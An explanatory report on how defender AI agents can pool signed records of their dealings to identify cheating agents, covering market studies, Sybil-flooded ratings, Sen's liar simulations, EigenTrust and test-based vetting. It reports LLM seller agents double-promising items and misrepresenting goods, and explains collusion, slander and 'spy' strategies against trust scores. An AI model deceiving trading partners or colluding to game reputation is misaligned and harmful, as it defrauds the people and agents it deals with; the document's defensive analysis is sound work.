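# Sharing interaction records among trusted defender agents to identify untrustworthy agents

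## Why one agent's own experience is not enough

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts for an owner by buying things, negotiating, calling other people's software and answering queries. Much of this work involves dealing with strangers' agents. Record sharing is one way to decide which of them to deal with. Agents that trust one another record their dealings with outsiders and share the records, so each can learn from the others' experience. Researchers on multi-agent systems (networks of agents that make their own decisions and affect one another) worked on versions of this idea well before agents used language models.

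The basic reason to share records is that several agents' dealings are more likely to reveal cheating than one agent's own. Suppose that an outside agent cheats at random in 30% of its dealings, and that five agents deal with it twice each. Each of the five has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of seeing no cheating, so an agent that relies on its own experience will miss the problem about half the time. If the five pool their records, the probability that none of the ten dealings shows cheating is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028. A single agent could reach the same figure only by dealing with the cheat ten times, and it should expect to be cheated in three of those dealings.

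The five agents are *defenders*, or *members* once they agree to share, and the agent they are judging is the *subject*. A *record* is what a member stores about one dealing, and a *report* is what it tells the others. A member may record that a parcel arrived two days late but report that it never arrived, either by mistake or out of malice. For any one member, its own two dealings are *direct evidence* and the eight it hears about are *second-hand evidence*. Its *pooled estimate* is the probability of good behaviour it calculates from both.

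In *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, Yu (2016) describes first-hand evidence and testimony from "witness agents", and adopts the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition of trust as A's estimate of the probability that B will do something on which A's welfare depends. Trust in this sense is specific to an action, so a member may trust a colleague's reports (*reporting trust*) and still not want to buy a used phone from it. Members can also share evidence without agreeing on what to do about it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) separates reputation, an agent's public history, from trust, a private threshold that varies with the task. An agent with a good history may still fall short of the threshold for a high-stakes job.

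The figure of 0.028 is somewhat doubtful because it assumes that victims notice when the subject cheats them, that all five members mean the same agent when they name the subject, and that all five tell the truth. It is also only the chance of seeing no bad dealing at all. Seeing one in ten would not prove that the subject cheats, since an honest seller with an unreliable courier might have the same record. Members need a method for weighing such a mixed history, but without sharing, about half the defenders have no bad dealing to weigh.

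### Thin evidence in agent markets

An agent may have no past dealings with most of the other agents in its market. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models spent a week trading personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, without asking the owners to approve sales. They closed 186 deals, which is five or six per agent. Since 69 agents form 2,346 possible pairs, more than nine in ten pairs never made a deal. The owners were colleagues, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the setting especially adversarial. In a larger market of strangers, each pair would presumably deal even less often.

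Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, simulated a less friendly market. A hundred agents traded second-hand goods for 30 simulated days. The researchers then put the model under test in control of 20 of them and ran the market for another week. They ordinarily instructed agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. All five tested models still tried to promise one item to several buyers, and did so more often when given sales targets and deadlines (107 cases, compared with 71 without them). When agents were instructed to exploit other traders, the share of the tested sellers' deals that closed with a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%, and reached 55.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

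Those shares probably overstate the harm to buyers, because the simulated platform counted a deal as complete when both sides confirmed it. In an audit that assumed a buyer who inspects the goods will spot the fault and refuse them, 137 of the 141 bad deals under ordinary instructions would have fallen through. The next buyer would still want to know about a refused sale.

A subject that cheats in 30% of its dealings is therefore realistic, since that rate is close to the average for these models when they are instructed to exploit. A subject that cheated at the ordinary rate of 15.4% would be harder to catch. One defender would see two clean dealings with probability 0.72. If five members pooled two dealings each, all ten would be clean with probability 0.19, so a group that size is too small to catch such a subject reliably.

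In one run, a seller that held a single tablet promised it to two buyers. Wang and colleagues observe that two such negotiations may each look reasonable in isolation. Each buyer has a record of an accepted offer, and only somebody who holds both records can see the conflict. Besides enlarging the sample, the second record turns the first into evidence of misconduct, which the first buyer could not have found by studying its own negotiation more carefully.

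Direct evidence also tends to arrive late. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated e-commerce market in which buyers learned the true quality of goods only after paying. Seller agents misrepresented quality when ratings were the only check on them, and did so less when they could stake money on their claims and lose it if a claim was false. The experiment used only GPT-4o, now an old model, but with any model, a buyer that learns only from its own purchases has to pay before it can find out whether a seller's claim was true.

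Agents that call tools or answer queries are no better placed than agents that buy and sell to judge others from their own experience. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, point out that the common protocols (Anthropic's Model Context Protocol for reaching tools, Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol for finding and messaging other agents) specify how the parties communicate but not whether they should trust each other. The Agent-to-Agent protocol gives each agent a card that describes its capabilities, but the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that these cards are the agent's own claims about itself. An agent that answers queries may also be harmed by a pattern that no single query reveals. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), for example, is about detecting groups of agents that gather information together while each of them stays within the rules.

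*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system, partly because each may hold private information and serve a different principal, meaning the person or organisation it acts for. A defence therefore cannot reliably detect a failure when the interaction that matters lies outside its view, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of such systems, points out. Pooling records widens that view but does not guarantee detection, since Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also warn that agents can embed coordination in traffic that looks benign even to an observer who reads all of it.

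One observer can be enough when an agent misbehaves persistently and the observer sees its messages. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) tests this case in a single team of cooperating agents, where the system removes an agent if a monitor flags more than 80% of its messages over the latest 20 queries. The rule caught every attacker in the tests and removed nobody when there was no attack. But a defender that meets an agent only twice never has 20 queries to judge, and an agent that cheats 30% of the time would usually stay under the 80% threshold even over 20 queries.

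Even when a defender identifies an untrustworthy agent, it may not warn the others. In *SentinelNet* (2025), a defence for agents that debate a question in rounds, each sentinel agent keeps its own blacklist, and a blacklisted agent can still talk to everyone who has not listed it. *SentinelNet* presents this as a merit because it preserves a variety of views in the debate. Private blacklists also confine a mistake to the agent that made it. In a market, however, each defender would have to be cheated by an untrustworthy agent before learning to avoid it.

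### Public ratings, certificates and closed networks

A defender can supplement its own evidence by consulting public ratings, relying on a central authority that certifies agents, or joining a closed network. These options differ mainly in whom the defender has to trust.

A user who relies on public ratings has to trust that the raters are real and independent of one another, that they have dealt with the agents they rate, and that their scores mean roughly the same thing. A recent trial of public ratings for AI agents went badly. ERC-8004, an open standard that keeps agents' identities and ratings on public blockchains, launched in January 2026 and drew more than 170,000 registrations within a few months. Xiong and colleagues collected every rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May. Raters need no earlier dealings with the agent and no deposit. The contract's only check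 on raters is to bar an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. The median cost of faking or wrecking a reputation was about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

The researchers flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as *Sybil identities*, meaning several identities under one controller. Discarding those reviewers' ratings left more than three quarters of the rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no rating. Large numbers of honest ratings do not help much either when the score is a plain average with no sensible limit on its inputs. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and the researchers calculated that a single crafted entry would bring that mean to zero. *AgentValve* (2026) argues that an agent that turned such a score directly into a payment decision could put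 an arbitrarily large sum at risk.

The ERC-8004 specification warns against averaging everyone's ratings and leaves users to choose whose ratings to count. That is good advice, but users still face the original problem, because they must now decide which raters to trust.

A central authority makes that choice on the user's behalf. In October 2025, Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which a merchant checks a cryptographic signature to see whether a request comes from an agent Visa has approved. The merchant has to trust the authority to admit the right agents and to expel the wrong ones promptly. The authority also usually certifies only identity or permission, so an agent with a valid signature can still promise one tablet to two people. Xiong and colleagues say that the certificates behind secure websites authenticate domains, not conduct, and *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy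 Agent Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly criticizes checks on agents because their results often remain one-time events.

Central lists also have continuing drawbacks. Biometric Update's *Indicio*, a report on a vendor's webinar in November 2026, gives the example of an airline that checks each customer's agent against such a list. The company that runs the list sees every booking and can charge for every check, and if it fails, the agents can stop working too. Indicio, the vendor, has an interest in pointing out these problems because it promotes an alternative, but they are ordinary consequences of relying on one company to run the list.

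In a closed network, the user must trust a short list of members, each for particular things such as honest reporting and secure storage. An outsider that invents a thousand identities gains no influence as long as no member listens to them. *AgentValve* applies related reasoning to payments. A malicious agent may create any number of Sybil identities in its own region of a trust network without increasing the capacity that honest agents extend to that region. This does not remove influence that honest members have already granted, so a member that turns bad keeps its influence until the others notice.

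Limiting the network to trusted members also reduces its coverage. If no member has dealt with the subject, the network has no records to share, whereas a public register might have some. The network also keeps some of the reliance on authority found in a central system. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* remarks that many ways of making reputation systems practical amount to setting up trusted authorities. A closed network does this on a small scale, since each member acts as an authority for the others on the dealings that only it saw.

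A defender can use more than one of these sources. Members need to know when they are dealing with an agent that another member has already met, and a certificate of identity is an obvious way to establish this. The members' records then supply the history of conduct that the certificate lacks.

Whether such a network is worth joining depends on three questions. How can members pool their records when each saw different dealings and may not be free to disclose everything about them? What must they be able to trust about one another, and about how they identify subjects, before they should believe the pooled result? How much should a member change its judgement of a subject based on dealings it did not see?

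## Choosing members and stating what each is trusted for

If five members pool ten dealings with a subject that cheats 30% of the time, the chance that they see no cheating is 0.028. This figure depends on seven assumptions. Every member reports honestly, recognises cheating when it happens and uses the same definition of misconduct. The members' observations are independent, and nobody has secretly taken control of a member. All five use the same name for the subject, and the subject treats them alike. If one assumption fails, the group can lose most of the benefit of pooling, or end up worse informed than a member that relied only on its own evidence.

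### What breaks when an assumption fails

A single liar who hides misconduct does limited harm. If one of the five reports two clean dealings regardless of what happened, the group still has eight useful dealings, and the chance that none of them shows cheating rises from 0.028 to about 0.058 (0.7⁸). Invented complaints can do more damage, because two of them among ten dealings give a blameless seller the record of one that cheats a fifth of the time.

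Incompetent members can do more harm than a liar of the first sort. Suppose that every member is honest but notices only half of the cheating it suffers. Each member then detects cheating in a given dealing with probability 0.15, and the chance of ten clean reports is 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.20, which is seven times what it would be if members noticed all the cheating.

Honest and competent members may still disagree about what counts as misconduct. Suppose a seller always ships a day late. One member treats lateness as a breach and reports two bad dealings, while the other four don't mind and report eight good ones. The pooled record shows a seller that fails one time in five, although it behaved the same way every time. The same problem arises among intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a computer or network for signs of attack. Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2011), in *Dirichlet-Based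 Trust Management for Effective Collaborative Intrusion Detection Networks*, note that one program ranks alerts on three levels and another on up to 100. They assume a function that converts every ranking to a scale from 0 to 1. This function preserves each program's order of severity, but somebody still has to decide whether one program's "medium" is as serious as another's.

Members' records are not independent if they count the same dealing more than once. If one member tells the other four about its two dealings and each of them reports those dealings as its own, the members will think they have records of ten dealings when they have only two. The chance of seeing no cheating is then back at 0.49.

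A member's history of accurate reports offers little protection if an attacker later takes over that member. Fung and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers controlled more than 10% of the computers on the internet in 2009. At a rate of 10%, a group of five would have a 41% chance of containing at least one compromised member (1 − 0.9⁵), assuming members are compromised independently.

Members also need to know when they are talking about the same agent. If a subject gives each of the five members a different name, they can't connect their five pairs of dealings, so each member again has a 0.49 chance of noticing nothing. If an honest seller shares a name with a dishonest one, the members will blame the honest seller for the other's misconduct.

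Lastly, accurate reports may not predict how the subject will treat the member reading them. Suppose a seller deals fairly with four large buyers and cheats a small one. The small buyer has two bad dealings of its own and hears of eight good ones, so a simple average puts the seller's good conduct at 80%. The small buyer would have done better to ignore the other members. Fung, Baysal and colleagues, from the same group as the 2011 study, address one version of this problem in an earlier paper, *Trust Management for Host-based Collaborative Intrusion Detection*. They give more weight to answers from nearby systems, because systems in the same region are likely to face similar attacks. In a market, a buyer might instead give more weight to reports from members that place orders of similar size or buy similar goods.

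A group can check a member's honesty, competence and security at admission and again later. It can also agree on a definition of misconduct and a rule against repeating other members' accounts. But even thorough vetting of members will not establish that the agent they report on uses only one name or treats everyone alike.

### Good partners and good reporters

Reporting trust covers both honesty and competence, and it is separate from trust in the member as a partner. The two are easy to confuse because the same agent often earns both, but a courier that delivers every parcel on time can still have reasons to lie in its reports. Sen (2002), in *Believing others*, points out that an agent may give a helpful colleague a bad rating so that others will leave the colleague more time to help the rater. In a market, a buyer that has found a cheap and reliable supplier has the same motive to keep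 quiet about it or to complain.

Conversely, a group may lose good evidence if it ignores a member's reports on suppliers because the member pays its bills late.

Trust in a member's reports can also vary by topic, since a member that judges delivery times well may be poor at judging whether software is safe. Recommending new members is a further task that requires judging whether other agents report honestly. An agent could be good at any one of these tasks and bad at the rest.

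### Liars in a group that believes everyone

Sen used a simulation to measure how much agents gain by sharing opinions of one another, and how much they lose when some of the opinions are false. In each run, 100 agents each had to deliver 500 packages from a central depot to destinations along four roads, one to three units away. An agent returned to the depot after each delivery, so a package for distance 3 took 6 units of time. Before setting out, it could ask another agent at the depot to take the package instead. A helper already going to distance 3 would need only 3 extra units to deliver such a package, and would save the asking agent 6.

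Favours therefore take the helper less time than they save the recipient, and agents that trade favours all finish sooner. A selfish agent can do even better by accepting favours and never returning them. Sen ran each experiment on ten randomly generated sets of deliveries, in which all agents had the same total distance to cover. An agent that delivered everything by itself would need about 2,000 units of time.

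The agents that return favours, which Sen calls *reciprocative*, agree to a request with this probability:

Pr(help) = 1 / (1 + exp((C − β × C_avg − B) / τ))

C is the extra time the favour would take, and C_avg is the helper's average time per task. B, the helper's balance with the asking agent, is the time that agent's favours have saved it minus the time it has spent on favours in return. The constant β sets how much time the helper will risk on a stranger, and τ sets how sharply the probability of helping falls as C rises. Sen set τ to 0.75 in most of the experiments.

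Suppose a favour costs 3 units, the helper's average task costs 4, and β is 2. The helper agrees to a stranger's request with probability above 0.99. If the stranger takes two such favours and returns neither, the balance is −6 and the probability that the helper agrees to another falls to 0.21. After a third unreturned favour, it is below 0.01. A selfish agent can therefore expect two or three favours from each helper before that helper stops agreeing, which adds up to more than 100 unreturned deliveries from 50 helpers.

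When agents relied only on their own experience, the results depended on how cautious they were. With β at 0.5, the more cautious setting, the reciprocative agents finished sooner than the selfish ones until about 80% of the population was selfish. With β at 2, the selfish agents finished sooner in every mixture Sen tried. But when only 10% of the agents were selfish, everybody did better with β at 2, because the reciprocative agents found one another more easily.

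Sen then had the reciprocative agents share their balances. Each helper replaced B with the sum of its own and all other agents' balances with the agent asking for help. If three helpers have each spent 3 units on a selfish agent, a fourth that has never met it sees a total of −9 and almost certainly refuses. Sharing greatly reduced selfish agents' gains, even at the generous setting, and those gains did not noticeably grow as selfish agents became more numerous. The reciprocative agents also did much better than without sharing.

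These helpers believed everyone, however, including the selfish agents. In the next experiment, selfish agents lied about any agent that had helped them. They reversed the sign of the balance, so they reported 6 units of help received as 6 units lost. The lies did little noticeable harm until liars made up about half the population. Beyond that point, false complaints outweighed the real history of mutual help, and the reciprocative agents stopped helping one another. *Believing Others* (Sen, Biswas and Debnath), an earlier version of the study with the same numbers of agents and packages, put the threshold at about 35%. Relying on either figure in a different system would be unwise.

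Colluding liars did serious harm once they exceeded about 20% of the population. They slandered the agents that had helped them and reported a balance of +10 with everyone else, including all the other selfish agents. This worked well when the helpers simply added up the balances. In a population with 20 colluders, each has 19 allies, which together give it 190 units of false credit. The helpers have to lose about that much to a colluder before its total turns negative, and one helper's own bad experience hardly affects the sum. The colluders did best at about 60% of the population, where they cut their workload by about half. The reciprocative agents did about 75% more work than if they had never cooperated with anyone.

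Sen's solution was to have each helper count only the reports of agents with which it had a positive balance, meaning those that had given it more help than they had taken. Selfish agents never help, so no helper counts their reports, true or false. In a population that was half selfish, the reciprocative agents took an average of 1,630 units of time and the colluding liars took 1,944. Compared with working alone, the reciprocative agents saved about 18% of their time and the liars saved less than 3%.

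The repair takes effect slowly because an agent has to receive help before it can believe anyone. Until then, selfish agents can exploit each helper in turn. When agents had only a few packages to deliver, the selfish agents finished slightly sooner than the reciprocative ones. The reciprocative agents finished clearly sooner only beyond about 100 packages each, which is still an improvement on the 500 or so needed by agents that shared nothing.

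Large populations cause a similar problem. With 500 packages per agent, the reciprocative agents' results improved as the population grew to 200 and then worsened. At 500 agents, the selfish agents did better because each could get a little help from each of many strangers. Sen suggests that agents in large populations should be more cautious about helping.

A more basic limitation is that the repair trusts reports from agents that have been good partners, and Sen's simulation assumes that helpful agents are always honest. Sen acknowledges this and says a fuller system would learn an agent's truthfulness separately from its helpfulness. The experiment therefore shows that a group can shut out liars that are also freeloaders, but not whether it can shut out liars that are good partners.

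Sen's agents also had to work out whom to believe while already dealing with everyone. A closed group can avoid some of the early losses by choosing its reporters beforehand, if it has a good way to choose them.

### Admitting agents with the same owner

The simplest rule is to admit only agents that belong to one owner. A company with five purchasing agents has no reason to make them lie to one another or to let one hide a good supplier from the rest. It can also give all five the same definition of misconduct and inspect their logs when their reports conflict. Fung and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which a system shares complete details of an alert within its local network but removes some before consulting less trusted outsiders.

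The main drawback is that the members' mistakes are less independent. Agents with one owner often run the same model with the same instructions, so a trick that fools one may fool them all. In the earlier example, members that each missed half of the cheating at random had a 0.20 chance of reporting ten clean dealings. Suppose instead that the subject's trick has an even chance of fooling their common model every time, and that the members otherwise recognise all cheating. The chance of ten clean reports is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.028, or about 0.51. A single agent that recognised all cheating would have a slightly lower chance of reporting only clean dealings after just two.

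Members with the same owner may also share passwords and servers, so an attacker that breaks into one may be able to control the whole group. Most owners don't have many agents, and a household with one shopping agent would have no other agents to pool records with.

### Testing members with known answers

Groups that admit agents with different owners can test them. Fung and colleagues designed such tests for a network of intrusion detection systems, in which a system that detects suspicious activity sends others a request to rate the danger. Some of the requests are fakes for which the sender already has the correct answer. They can come from a database of known malware, from past attacks that an administrator has confirmed, or from traffic caught by *honeypots*, decoy machines set up to attract attackers. The fakes look like real requests, so that a dishonest system can't pick out the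 tests and behave well only on those.

The scoring takes account of how hard the question was and whether the answer was too high or too low. Suppose that, on a danger scale from 0 to 1, the right answer is 0.6 and a member answers 0.2. With the settings in the 2011 simulations, that answer scores about 0.04 if the question was very easy (difficulty 0.1) and 0.31 if it was very hard (difficulty 0.9). An answer of 1.0 to the hard question, which is too high by the same amount, scores 0.52. The researchers penalise underestimates more heavily because a missed attack is usually worse than a false alarm.

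The tester combines these scores into a trust value for each member. It starts at a neutral 0.5 and gives recent answers more weight than old ones. It also calculates how uncertain the value is, and counts a member's advice only when the lower end of the value's likely range is above a threshold, which was 0.8 in the simulations. The uncertainty also determines how often each member is tested. Members clearly above or below the threshold receive about two tests a day, while those just above it receive up to 20.

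Trust values in the simulation took about 30 days to settle. New members spent a probation period of the same length answering questions without influencing anyone's decisions. This discourages a bad member from rejoining under a new name, since the new identity has to earn trust from the beginning.

Tests catch incompetence as well as dishonesty, but a low score doesn't show which one caused it. The earlier design by Fung and colleagues helps separate them by letting members answer "don't know". These answers gradually move a member's trust value towards the 0.5 given to strangers. With the researchers' preferred setting, a member that scores 0.9 on the questions it answers and declines 40% of them has a trust value of about 0.84. A member that scores 0.2 and declines the same share rises only to about 0.24. An honest member with little expertise therefore does better to admit ignorance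 than to guess.

The researchers tested this design against ten expert systems that always reported the opposite of what they believed. They chose experts because a liar that knows the right answer can do the most harm. After 100 days of tests, they launched one attack a day for 50 days. Very few systems became infected when members used the trust values, but the liars increased infections when members believed everyone equally.

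Past tests are less useful against a member that turns bad later. In the 2011 study, one of seven advisers behaved honestly for 50 days and then began giving the most harmful answer it could. The quality of the combined advice fell sharply on the first day. It recovered once that adviser's trust value had dropped, and did so faster than in a rival system that gave old and new answers equal weight. But the recovery could not undo the first day's damage, so members should be wary of basing a high-stakes decision on one colleague's report, however good its record.

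The method is also harder to apply to records of dealings. An intrusion detection system can send the same suspicious file to several members and compare their answers with the truth. But a member that reports "this seller never sent my parcel" is describing something that only it and the seller saw, so it could pass every test of judgement and still lie about that parcel. A closer test would be for one member to run a decoy seller, send some parcels late on purpose, and compare the other members' reports with what it did. This would cost more than sending files, because somebody has to pay for the purchases. Fung and colleagues remark that experience is much cheaper to acquire in their setting than in e-commerce.

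### Admitting members by referral

Testing every applicant takes time, so a member may prefer to rely on other members who already know the applicant. Fung and colleagues decided not to judge members by such referrals, because colluding systems could damage the reputations of honest ones. The best-known method for making referrals safer is EigenTrust. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes the method, which was designed for file-sharing networks with many fake files. Users chose whom to download from based on its scores. A network of defenders could use the same calculation to decide whose reports to count.

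Each agent scores every agent it has dealt with by subtracting the number of bad dealings from the number of good ones, and treats a negative score as zero. It then divides each score by the sum of all its scores, so that its ratings of others add up to 1. This prevents an agent from gaining influence by claiming thousands of good dealings with a friend.

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have worked together. A has had seven good dealings and one bad one with B, a difference of 6, and three good and one bad with C, a difference of 2. A divides each difference by their sum, 8, which gives B a rating of 6/8 and C a rating of 2/8. B has had equally good experiences with A and C. C has had good experiences with B, but its dealings with A have been half good and half bad.

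| Agent giving the rating | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| C | 0 | 1 | – |

EigenTrust weights each rating by the score of the agent that gave it. Since those scores depend on other ratings, the algorithm starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. It also sets aside a fixed share of trust for *pre-trusted peers*, which are agents that the group trusts without a calculation, such as its founders. If A is the only founder and the share is 20%, the rules for each round are:

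- new score of A = 0.8 × (0.5 × B's score) + 0.2
- new score of B = 0.8 × (0.75 × A's score + 1 × C's score)
- new score of C = 0.8 × (0.25 × A's score + 0.5 × B's score)

The calculation begins with all the trust in A, the founder. After one round, A has 0.2, B has 0.6 and C has 0.2. After two rounds the scores are 0.44, 0.28 and 0.28, and they settle at about 0.362, 0.404 and 0.234. B overtakes A because A and C both rate it highly. Scores also settle quickly in larger networks; Kamvar and colleagues needed fewer than ten rounds for 1,000 agents.

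The founder's share matters most when other agents collude. If B and C rate only each other and A has had no good dealings with either, A keeps all the trust, and B and C gain none from their ratings of each other. In the researchers' simulations, a ring of malicious agents offered only fake files and vouched for one another. When the ring made up 40% of the network, about 87% of downloads were fake if users picked sources at random, and about 10% if they used the scores. Most of the remaining fakes came from honest mistakes.

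EigenTrust, like Sen's repair, assumes that an agent that gives good service will also give honest ratings. Suppose that B still serves A well but is secretly working with C, which now cheats A. A's rating of C falls to zero, so A gives all its trust to B, while B and C give all their trust to each other. The scores settle at 0.200 for A, 0.444 for B and 0.356 for C. C has raised its score from 0.234 by cheating the founder, A, with B's support, and it now scores higher than A. A's complaint only removes A's own support for C, because EigenTrust treats a bad history the same as no history.

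Kamvar and colleagues tested this strategy under the name "malicious spies". Some agents supplied good files and used the trust they earned to support others that supplied fakes. To cause 5,000 fake downloads, the malicious agents had to provide about 400 good files in total, compared with more than 1,000 when each agent tried to disguise itself by mixing good files with bad ones. The scores still reduced fake downloads compared with choosing at random, but using spies was the least demanding way around them.

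Giving the founders a larger share limits what spies can gain. If A's share is 50%, C's score in the example falls to 0.167. However, the group then depends more on its founders, and agents the founders have never met find it harder to earn trust. Kamvar and colleagues suggest choosing very few pre-trusted agents and warn that none should belong to a malicious group. They leave open how to choose these agents well, so a network that admits members by referral still needs another way to judge its first members.

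The scores also only rank agents against one another. They always add up to 1, so a group of three excellent reporters could receive the same scores as a group of three terrible ones. A group that wants a minimum standard for admission would need to combine referrals with tests like Fung and colleagues', which compare each answer with the truth.

A could have avoided promoting C by keeping a separate entry for each thing it trusts B to do. A might record that B is a reliable supplier, that B's reports on delivery times were right in 46 of 50 tests, and that nobody has checked B's recommendations of new members. B's good service would then bring it more business from A without affecting whether A believes C. Each entry also needs a date, because a member that passed its tests in the spring may have changed owners, switched models or been compromised by the autumn.

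## Recording a dealing so that others can use it safely

A member can be honest and competent and still send the others something they can't use. "Bad seller, avoid" doesn't identify the seller or explain what went wrong, and nobody can check it. A usable record has at least seven fields. In this invented example, a member has tried to buy a used tablet:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Agent 4127 in the registry on the Base blockchain; fingerprint of its software version |
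| Task and context | Purchase of one used tablet, listing 88213, for £180, delivery due 12 May |
| Time | Seller accepted 4 May, cancelled 6 May; member wrote the record 7 May |
| Outcome | No tablet; full refund on 7 May |
| Evidence | Fingerprint of the seller's signed acceptance; bank reference for the refund |
| Member's judgement | Broken agreement, judged from the seller's messages; fairly confident |
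| Signature | Member 3, record number 41 |

The outcome and the judgement have separate fields because members disagree about what counts as misconduct. In the earlier example, the seller always shipped a day late. If all five members had recorded the promised and actual dates, each reader could have applied its own standard, so a strict reader would have counted ten bad dealings and a tolerant reader none.

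The context matters because good conduct in one kind of work may be weak evidence about another. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work an agent does. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate. A second has completed only 50, with an 88% success rate, but has also done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate. Separate cards would favour the second agent for a security audit, whereas a single score would probably favour the first. The paper reports no experiments on the proposal. In a small group, each card may also hold very little evidence, since a member with two recorded dealings may have one on each of two cards.

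The dates let readers give less weight to old conduct. The listing number lets two members discover that a seller promised both of them the same tablet.

The fingerprint in the evidence field, usually called a hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file will almost certainly change the string. The member can therefore keep the seller's message private and, if somebody later disputes the record, show that the message is the same one it had on 7 May. A hash doesn't prove that the file was genuine, since a member could invent a conversation and hash that. The seller's signature on the acceptance is better evidence because the member can't forge it.

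The member's signature covers all the other fields, so recipients can confirm who wrote the record and that nobody has altered it since, though the contents may still be false. *AEP* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for agents with different owners, in which each agent numbers and signs the entries in its log. With signed, numbered records, if a member sends different versions of record 41 to different colleagues, two colleagues who compare conflicting copies can prove the dishonesty from the member's own signatures. The number also helps members avoid counting one dealing several times when colleagues pass the record on.

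### Transcripts, counts and verdicts

Members don't have to share this much. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) used a simulator in which five defender programs each protected one part of a computer network and could see only that part. Some ran on language models, and others were trained by trial and error. At each step, a defender could broadcast only eight bits to the others.

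The researchers use the first five bits to flag suspicious activity, one for each defender's part of the network. The next two bits grade the damage in the sender's own part: none, a scan or attempted break-in, an attacker in control at user level, or one in control at administrator level. The last bit is 1 if the sender is busy. For example, a defender sends 00001100 if it has seen suspicious activity from the fifth part of the network, has an attacker in control at user level, and is free.

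Eight bits are enough for this because defenders in the simulator already know who sent the message, which step they are on and what each part of the network is called. But the message can't identify the affected machine, and it carries no evidence, so a recipient can only believe it or ignore it. Castro and colleagues believe that the format gives defenders enough information to choose better actions, but their experiments varied the defenders and the attackers and did not compare message formats. Eight bits also leave no room for an attacker's instructions to a language model, which is a clear safety advantage.

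In a market, members have more choice about what to send:

| What a member shares | What the recipient can check | What the member discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict ("avoid") | Only who sent it | Its opinion, and probably that it has dealt with the subject |
| Counts (8 good, 2 bad) | Whether its experience resembles other members' | How often it deals with the subject |
| Structured record | Dates, payments and conflicts with other records | What it bought, when and for how much |
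| Raw transcript | The exact agreement and whether the judgement was fair | Everything in the conversation, possibly including addresses and its bargaining tactics |

Verdicts are hard to combine. One member may send "avoid" after one bad dealing in two, and another after 30 in 100. The recipient sees two identical warnings, although the second is based on 50 times as many dealings. If the members send counts instead, the recipient can add them to get 31 bad dealings in 102. It still can't tell whether the members used the same definition of "bad", or whether the agent promised them both the same tablet. Counts can also be commercially sensitive. A manufacturer that reports 400 purchases from one battery supplier reveals a lot about its production to the other members.

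A numerical score is an improvement only if everyone uses the same scale. The contracts behind ERC-8004, the public registry described earlier, accept almost any number under any label. Xiong and colleagues found that ratings labelled "review" on Ethereum had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or higher. Some reviewers apparently marked out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 764 entries were above 100, and nearly all were revenue figures.

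Transcripts solve most of these problems, but they disclose the most and take the longest to read. A sensible compromise is for each member to keep its own transcripts and circulate structured records, with a hash of the transcript in the evidence field. A member facing a high-stakes decision can then ask a colleague for the relevant transcript. Some systems for wider communities also collect more than a score. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, 2026) describes one of these, Cairn, a platform on which agents share ratings backed by evidence.

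### Judging an outcome without knowing the right answer

A customer knows whether a tablet they ordered arrived, but if they buy a market forecast from an agent, they may not know for a year whether it was any good, and may never know whether a better agent would have done the same.

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difficulty defeats classical reputation methods in multi-agent debate. In such a debate, several agents answer the same question, may revise their answers after seeing one another's, and have their answers combined into one. Classical methods rate a dealing between two parties by its visible outcome. According to the paper, a debate's only visible outcome is the combined answer, so nobody observes what each agent contributed. Attackers can also steer the group to an answer that looks reasonable but is wrong, and a method that relied on appearances would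 give them credit for it.

The first part of this argument is a little too strong. In the researchers' own model, every agent can see all the others' proposed answers, but nobody has a reliable way to tell which were right. That is still a serious gap, and it exists wherever agents sell advice or analysis.

MiniRep, the researchers' system, fills the gap with estimates. It scores each proposal partly by how much it agrees with the others, without treating agents that run the same model as independent. A small language model also judges whether the content is correct, and a separate detector checks for signs of manipulation, such as an attempt to override instructions. These scores affect the agent's influence on the current answer and later ones.

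The researchers illustrate the benefit of checking the answers themselves with an example in which ten agents have to find the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the correct answer, (3, −1), while three dishonest agents with excellent histories agree on (3, 1). If each dishonest agent has a weight of 5 and each honest agent a weight of 2, the wrong answer wins by 15 to 14. Checking the answers gives the honest majority a chance to win despite their lower weights.

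In tests with three attackers among ten agents, MiniRep got 62.0% of competition mathematics problems right, compared with 54.4% for the best of seven other methods. On programming tasks, the scores were nearly equal, at 78.2% and 77.9%. Without attackers, MiniRep did slightly worse on programming than a simple majority vote. The tests also left out the debate, because every method worked from the same stored first answers, so the agents could not talk one another into a mistake. The older reputation methods also received quality feedback after each task, which suggests that MiniRep's advantage came largely from checking the current answers.

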